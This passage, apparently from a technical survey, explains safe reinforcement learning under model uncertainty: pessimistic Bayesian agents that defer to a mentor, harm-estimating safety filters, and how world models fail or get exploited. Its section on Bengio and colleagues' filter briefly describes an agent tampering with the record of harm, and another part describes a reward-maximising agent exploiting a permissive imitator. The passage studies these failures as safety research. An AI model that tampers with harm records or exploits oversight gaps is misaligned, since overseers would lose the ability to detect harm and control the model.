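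The proof requires at least one of the M models to be close to the truth. If a randomly drawn model is close enough with probability p, it again takes about 3/p draws to be 95% confident of getting one. This probability falls exponentially with the number of state variables. If the chance of being close enough on each variable is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, two variables require about 66,000 models and four require about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer models are enough in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover such small samples.

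SBSRL stayed within the safety limit throughout training and reached nearly optimal returns on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. A version that checked safety only under the average model broke the limit on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than versions of ActSafe, an earlier safe method, that used their first three or five episodes only for exploration.

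The researchers then used an ensemble of neural networks to train a remote-controlled racing car to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres. Over three training runs, the car improved on its starting policy and remained safe, while a version that used only the average cost estimate had more costly collisions. The starting policy came from recorded drives, and the theory likewise assumes at least one policy that is safe under every model the designer initially considers possible. Without such a policy, even the first episode could be disastrous, and the agent would need another source of safe behaviour, such as a human mentor it can defer to.

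## Failures the model has never seen

A planner can avoid a danger only if at least one of the models it considers contains that danger. Most of the methods described so far fit their models to data, so they miss any danger that is absent from the data and that no designer thought to add. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* offers a theoretical solution. Their agent begins with a huge collection of world models, including some in which an untried action ends in disaster, and ignores a model only once observations have made it improbable.

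### A worst case over the most plausible worlds

Each world in the collection is a model that predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. Every world starts with a non-zero prior probability, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule after each step. The agent then does the following:

1. Rank the worlds by posterior probability.
2. Keep worlds from the top of the list until their probabilities add up to more than β, for example 0.95.
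3. For each policy, find the lowest average return under any of the worlds it kept.
4. Select the policy for which this minimum, the pessimistic value, is highest.
5. Decide whether to follow this policy or to let a mentor choose the next action.

Steps 3 and 4 solve a robust decision problem in which each member of the uncertainty set is a complete dynamics model, so the agent is still risk-neutral about randomness within each model.

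Suppose a robot starts with the earlier five models of the ledge, all equally likely, and then crosses 20 times without a fall:

| Model | Chance of a fall | Value of the ledge | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.01 | 8.9 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.01 | 8.9 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.02 | 7.8 | 0.19 |
| E | 0.10 | −1 | 0.04 |

At β = 0.9 the robot keeps models A to D. The ledge is worth at least 7.8 under all of them, so the robot crosses again. At β = 0.99 it also has to keep model E, so it takes the road, which is worth 5.8.

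A robot that always takes the road learns nothing more about the ledge, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, who can be a person or a policy the designers already trust. The agent keeps a second posterior distribution over the policies the mentor might be following. At each step, it draws one world model and one mentor policy at random and calculates the return that policy would get in that world. If this return exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the real mentor chooses the action. In the example, the robot might draw model B and a mentor policy that crosses the ledge, which gives a return of 8.9. The pessimistic value is 5.8, so the mentor will sometimes take over. Each safe crossing by the mentor makes model E less likely.

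Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between rewards of 1 and ½, and the agent learns to take the larger reward more than half the time.

### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

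The main safety theorem covers any event E that has not happened yet, such as a robot's first fire. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c w)

the agent never takes an action that makes E happen for the first time, although the mentor might. Here w is the prior probability of the true world, and c compares it with an imaginary twin. The twin behaves exactly like the true world until E happens, after which every reward is zero forever. Its prior probability is c times w. The proof goes as follows:

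1. Until E happens, the two worlds make identical predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. The twin always remains c times as probable as the true world.
2. The true world's probability is unlikely ever to fall far below w. For example, the chance that it ever falls to a tenth of w is at most 10%. The twin's probability is therefore unlikely to fall far below cw.
3. If β is close enough to 1, all the worlds that the agent drops have less probability together than the twin has alone. The agent must therefore have kept the twin.
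4. In the twin, an action that causes E earns nothing, so its pessimistic value is zero. The agent takes an action with a higher pessimistic value or, if there is none, defers to the mentor.

The collection already contains a twin for every event that its models are complex enough to detect, so nobody has to describe E or recognise it as dangerous. A worst case over recorded outcomes includes no such twins. The pessimistic prediction about a first fire comes from the prior, and only observing a fire could refute it.

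The required β can be very close to 1. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, a 95% guarantee requires β = 0.99995. Events that take longer to describe usually have less probable twins, so they require a β even closer to 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions at first, which should raise the probability of the true world before the agent takes over.

The theorem also applies equally to good and bad novelties. A sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves both starting a fire and crossing a new bridge to the mentor, because neither has happened before. If the mentor crosses the bridge and rewards continue, this refutes the twin in which crossing ends all reward, and the agent may cross from then on. The theory requires every real reward to be above some positive minimum because, if a real reward could be zero, it would match the twin's prediction and the agent might defer forever.

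The other assumptions are that rewards have an upper limit, that the true world is in the collection, and that computing power is unlimited. The last two are hard to satisfy together. No computer could calculate the posterior for a collection of all computable worlds, which would very probably include the true one, while a collection small enough to compute with may leave it out.

### How much help an agent needs

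The guarantee that the agent will match the mentor is weak because it compares the two from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has already broken its wheels only has to do as well as a mentor with broken wheels. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object to this kind of guarantee in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help or prior knowledge, no agent can tell which is which, and it can't undo a wrong choice.

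A mentor helps only if the agent can generalise from the answers. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The paper's positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that would be learnable if mistakes were harmless.

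The 2025 paper extends this result to collecting reward. Its agent asks for help in states unlike any it has seen and assumes that knowledge carries over between similar states. Its requests for help and its total shortfall in reward both grow more slowly than the number of steps. The shortfall is measured against a mentor who started from the same state and never made the agent's mistakes. But learning can be very slow. The bound on the shortfall after T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions of the state. Halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten.

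A designer might instead train a model to imitate the mentor and limit how far the agent's policy can diverge from it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this limit is weak in new situations if the imitator averages over many hypotheses about the mentor. For each hypothesis, there is another in which the mentor behaves the same way until some unprecedented event and then pursues reward by any means. The data can't refute this second hypothesis before the event, so the imitator gives some probability to the actions it predicts, and an agent that maximises reward can exploit this. Irrefutable hypotheses therefore make an averaging imitator more permissive, whereas they make Cohen and Hutter's agent more cautious because it takes a minimum over them.

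Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning, and its behaviour supported part of their argument. They propose replacing the averaging imitator with the one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which gets help from the demonstrator when it is uncertain. With this imitator, events that would be extremely unlikely if the demonstrator were acting remain unlikely. They could not test this because the imitator cannot be computed exactly and nobody had a suitable approximation.

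### A cautious estimate of harm

These ideas can also be used without making a planner pessimistic about reward. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a check that rejects another agent's proposed actions if they are too likely to cause harm. The paper compares estimating this risk to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is right. The committee's average estimate can be too low if the right member is outvoted. Using the highest estimate avoids this, but that estimate may come from a far-fetched theory, so the paper proposes two ways to take plausibility into account.

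The first method applies to independent samples from a fixed source. It multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm that the theory predicts, then takes the prediction of the theory with the highest product as its estimate. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but they do not show how much data is enough.

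The second also works when the agent's own changing behaviour produces the data. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all theories ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest risk under any of these theories. Here α determines which theories count as plausible, not a percentile of outcomes, but a smaller value again means more caution. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never too low.

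In the example with 20 safe crossings, the average estimate of the chance of a fall is 0.012. The product rule selects model D, which gives an estimate of 0.02. For the second rule with δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so model E stays in the set and the estimate is 0.10. If E is true, the product rule's estimate is five times too low, because 20 crossings are too few. After about 34 safe crossings, the second rule would also drop E. If E were true, the chance of 34 safe crossings would be 2.8%, which is within the permitted 5%.

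The paper tests both rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. The agent knows ten features of each arm but not which features increase the reward, so there are 1,024 possible theories. A safety filter blocks any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a threshold. Over 10,000 episodes, the product rule and the second rule with a small α were extremely conservative, causing few explosions but earning little reward. With α close to 1, the second rule rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

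The useful settings therefore had no guarantee. Each theory has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00005, and the bound guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. Even a filter using the true probabilities was unsafe with a loose threshold, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

Bengio and colleagues also discuss an agent that tampers with the record of harm. One theory might define harm as what really happens, and another as what the record shows. Both make the same predictions until the first tampering, so data can't distinguish them before then. If α is small enough, the filter keeps both, and it can block the first tampering if the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful. But some simple theories will also classify harmless actions as harmful. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit the resulting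 overcaution, though they suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a harm-estimating filter of this kind for advanced AI systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) analyses how to train the predictor behind such a filter, and proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce one that dangerously underestimates harm. However, the proof compares the predictor with the ideal posterior given the data, not with the real world. The paper leaves open whether the data contain enough information for that posterior to identify the relevant hazards.

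### When the true world is missing

All of these Bayesian guarantees fail if the true world has a prior probability of zero. Suppose the ledge is safe except in frost, when every crossing ends in a fall, and frost occurs on 1% of days. Each of the robot's models ignores temperature and assigns the same chance of a fall to every crossing. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on models that put this chance at about 1%. That is correct on average, but on a frosty morning the true chance is 100%, and even the most pessimistic plausible model puts it near 1%.

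More data of the same kind makes this worse because it rules out the models that predict frequent falls. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A theory can be close by this measure and still be badly wrong about a rare situation. Adding temperature to the models as a variable would fix the problem, but someone first has to realise that temperature matters.

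An ensemble has the same weakness if its members share an error. If each of five networks independently had a 10% chance of missing an obstacle, all five would miss it only once in 100,000 cases. But if they miss it because the camera can't see it, all five fail together in 10% of cases. Their predictions then agree, so a method that measures uncertainty by disagreement treats the situation as familiar. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path and selects it. It also warns that the model that predicts the future and the component that chooses or evaluates actions can fail together when they share data and representations.

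### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation as a case where the model gives one policy a higher value than another, but the true values are in the opposite order. It proves that if a set of policies contains some randomised policy and all small variations on it, there are only three possibilities: the model ranks every pair correctly, the model's values or the true values are the same for every policy, or the model reverses some pair. A model therefore can't avoid reversals by giving equal values to only some of the policies that really differ. The result also holds if the set is restricted to nearly optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones.

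The proof considers small changes to a policy. Suppose a route has two forks, and the ledge really gains 3 over the road at the first fork and 1 at the second, while the model predicts a gain of 2 at each:

| Policy | Chance of taking the first ledge | Chance of taking the second ledge | Real gain | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

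P performs better in reality, but the model predicts a better outcome for Q. Unless the real and predicted values respond to every small change in the policy in the same proportions, some combination of changes will raise one and lower the other. If they do so everywhere, they rank all policies identically.

This example also shows how strict the definition is. The best policy, both in the model and in reality, is to take both ledges every time, so an agent that fully optimises in the model will choose correctly. The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that an optimiser will choose the worse policy from such a pair or lose much by doing so. A short list of policies may contain no reversed pair. In one example from the paper, every possible model ranks the same three policies correctly.

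To separate serious reversals from trivial ones, the paper counts only those in which the model and reality each prefer a different policy by more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal can occur if

1 / (1 − γ) ≤ ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

The left side is the effective planning horizon, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. On the right, δ is the model's largest error for any state and action, measured by total variation. The less accurate the model, the shorter the horizon must be. Ruling out reversals worth more than a tenth of the maximum return requires δ to be at most 0.012 for γ = 0.9 and 0.0011 for γ = 0.99.

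The limit is tight. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks down permanently. One setting never causes a breakdown, the other causes one with probability 0.01 per step, and the model confuses the two. With γ = 0.99, the safe setting has an expected return of 100 and the other about 50, so an error of one percentage point halves the return. The formula is also hard to apply to an unfamiliar action, because nobody knows how large the model's error is there. If δ could be close to 1, the safe horizon shrinks to about 1 + ε steps.

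### Whether cautious objectives escape

These results concern average returns. They don't carry over automatically to percentiles or worst cases, because the proof relies on values changing smoothly as the policy changes, while a minimum can switch abruptly from one outcome to another. But rankings can clearly be reversed under cautious objectives too. Suppose the ledge really has a 1% chance of a fall, and consider two wrong models, one without falls and one with a 10% chance:

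| Objective | Road | Ledge in reality | Ledge in the model without falls | Ledge in the model with 10% falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.8 | 8.9 | 10 | −1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 4 | −12 | 10 | −100 |
| Worst case | 4 | −100 | 10 | −100 |

With the model that exaggerates the risk, the average ranks the two routes incorrectly, but CVaR and the worst case rank them as they would with an accurate model. The reverse happens with the model that omits falls: the average ranks the routes correctly, and CVaR and the worst case rank them incorrectly. The worst case ignores probabilities, so errors in them don't affect it, but it has no protection against a missing outcome.

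CVaR uses probabilities, but it can magnify an error in them by up to 1/α. Omitting a 1% chance of a fall shifts the ledge's average outcome by 1.1 and its CVaR at α = 0.05 by 22. The smaller α is, the more the robot depends on the model including every serious danger.

A worst case over a set of models still guarantees a minimum average return if the true model is in the set. The ranking may be wrong, as when a robot takes the road although the ledge is better, but the robot then only misses some reward and still gets the 5.8 it expected. If the true model is outside the set, the average return can also fall below the guaranteed minimum.

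### Uncertainty estimates for a different policy

A set that reliably contains the truth in tests may stop doing so when the agent changes its behaviour. For example, the conformal guarantee behind LUCID's limits can fail when a planner chooses different actions, even if the environment and the model stay the same.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured the effect with a world model that predicts visual features of the next camera image. They used 192 recorded transitions from a real Franka arm that was picking, pushing and folding objects. For calibration they mostly sampled small movements, and for testing they mostly sampled large ones, on which the model is less accurate. They then built prediction sets that should contain the real next image's features 90% of the time:

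| Difference between calibration and test data (total variation) | Ordinary coverage | Coverage after reweighting | Effective number of calibration samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Under the largest shift, a planner that took the worst case over the ordinary sets would not have considered the actual outcome in 45% of transitions.

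The reweighted version gives more weight to calibration samples whose states and actions are more common under the new policy. The weights come from a classifier trained to distinguish old states and actions from new ones, so the method doesn't need the outcomes of the new actions. But a few samples end up with much of the total weight. Under the largest shift, 500 samples are equivalent to only about 73 equally weighted ones. Capping each weight at 5 raised this number to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8%.

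Mittal and Gupta created the shift by resampling recorded data, not by running a planner that searches for high predicted returns. Their guarantee covers one prediction at a time, not a whole rollout, and holds on average over the states and actions the new policy produces. It also requires the environment to respond to each state and action as before. The old data must include every kind of state and action the new policy uses, so if a robot never crossed the ledge while collecting data, there are no crossings to reweight. In their strongest test, the weights make some large movements count about 20 times as much as they otherwise would.
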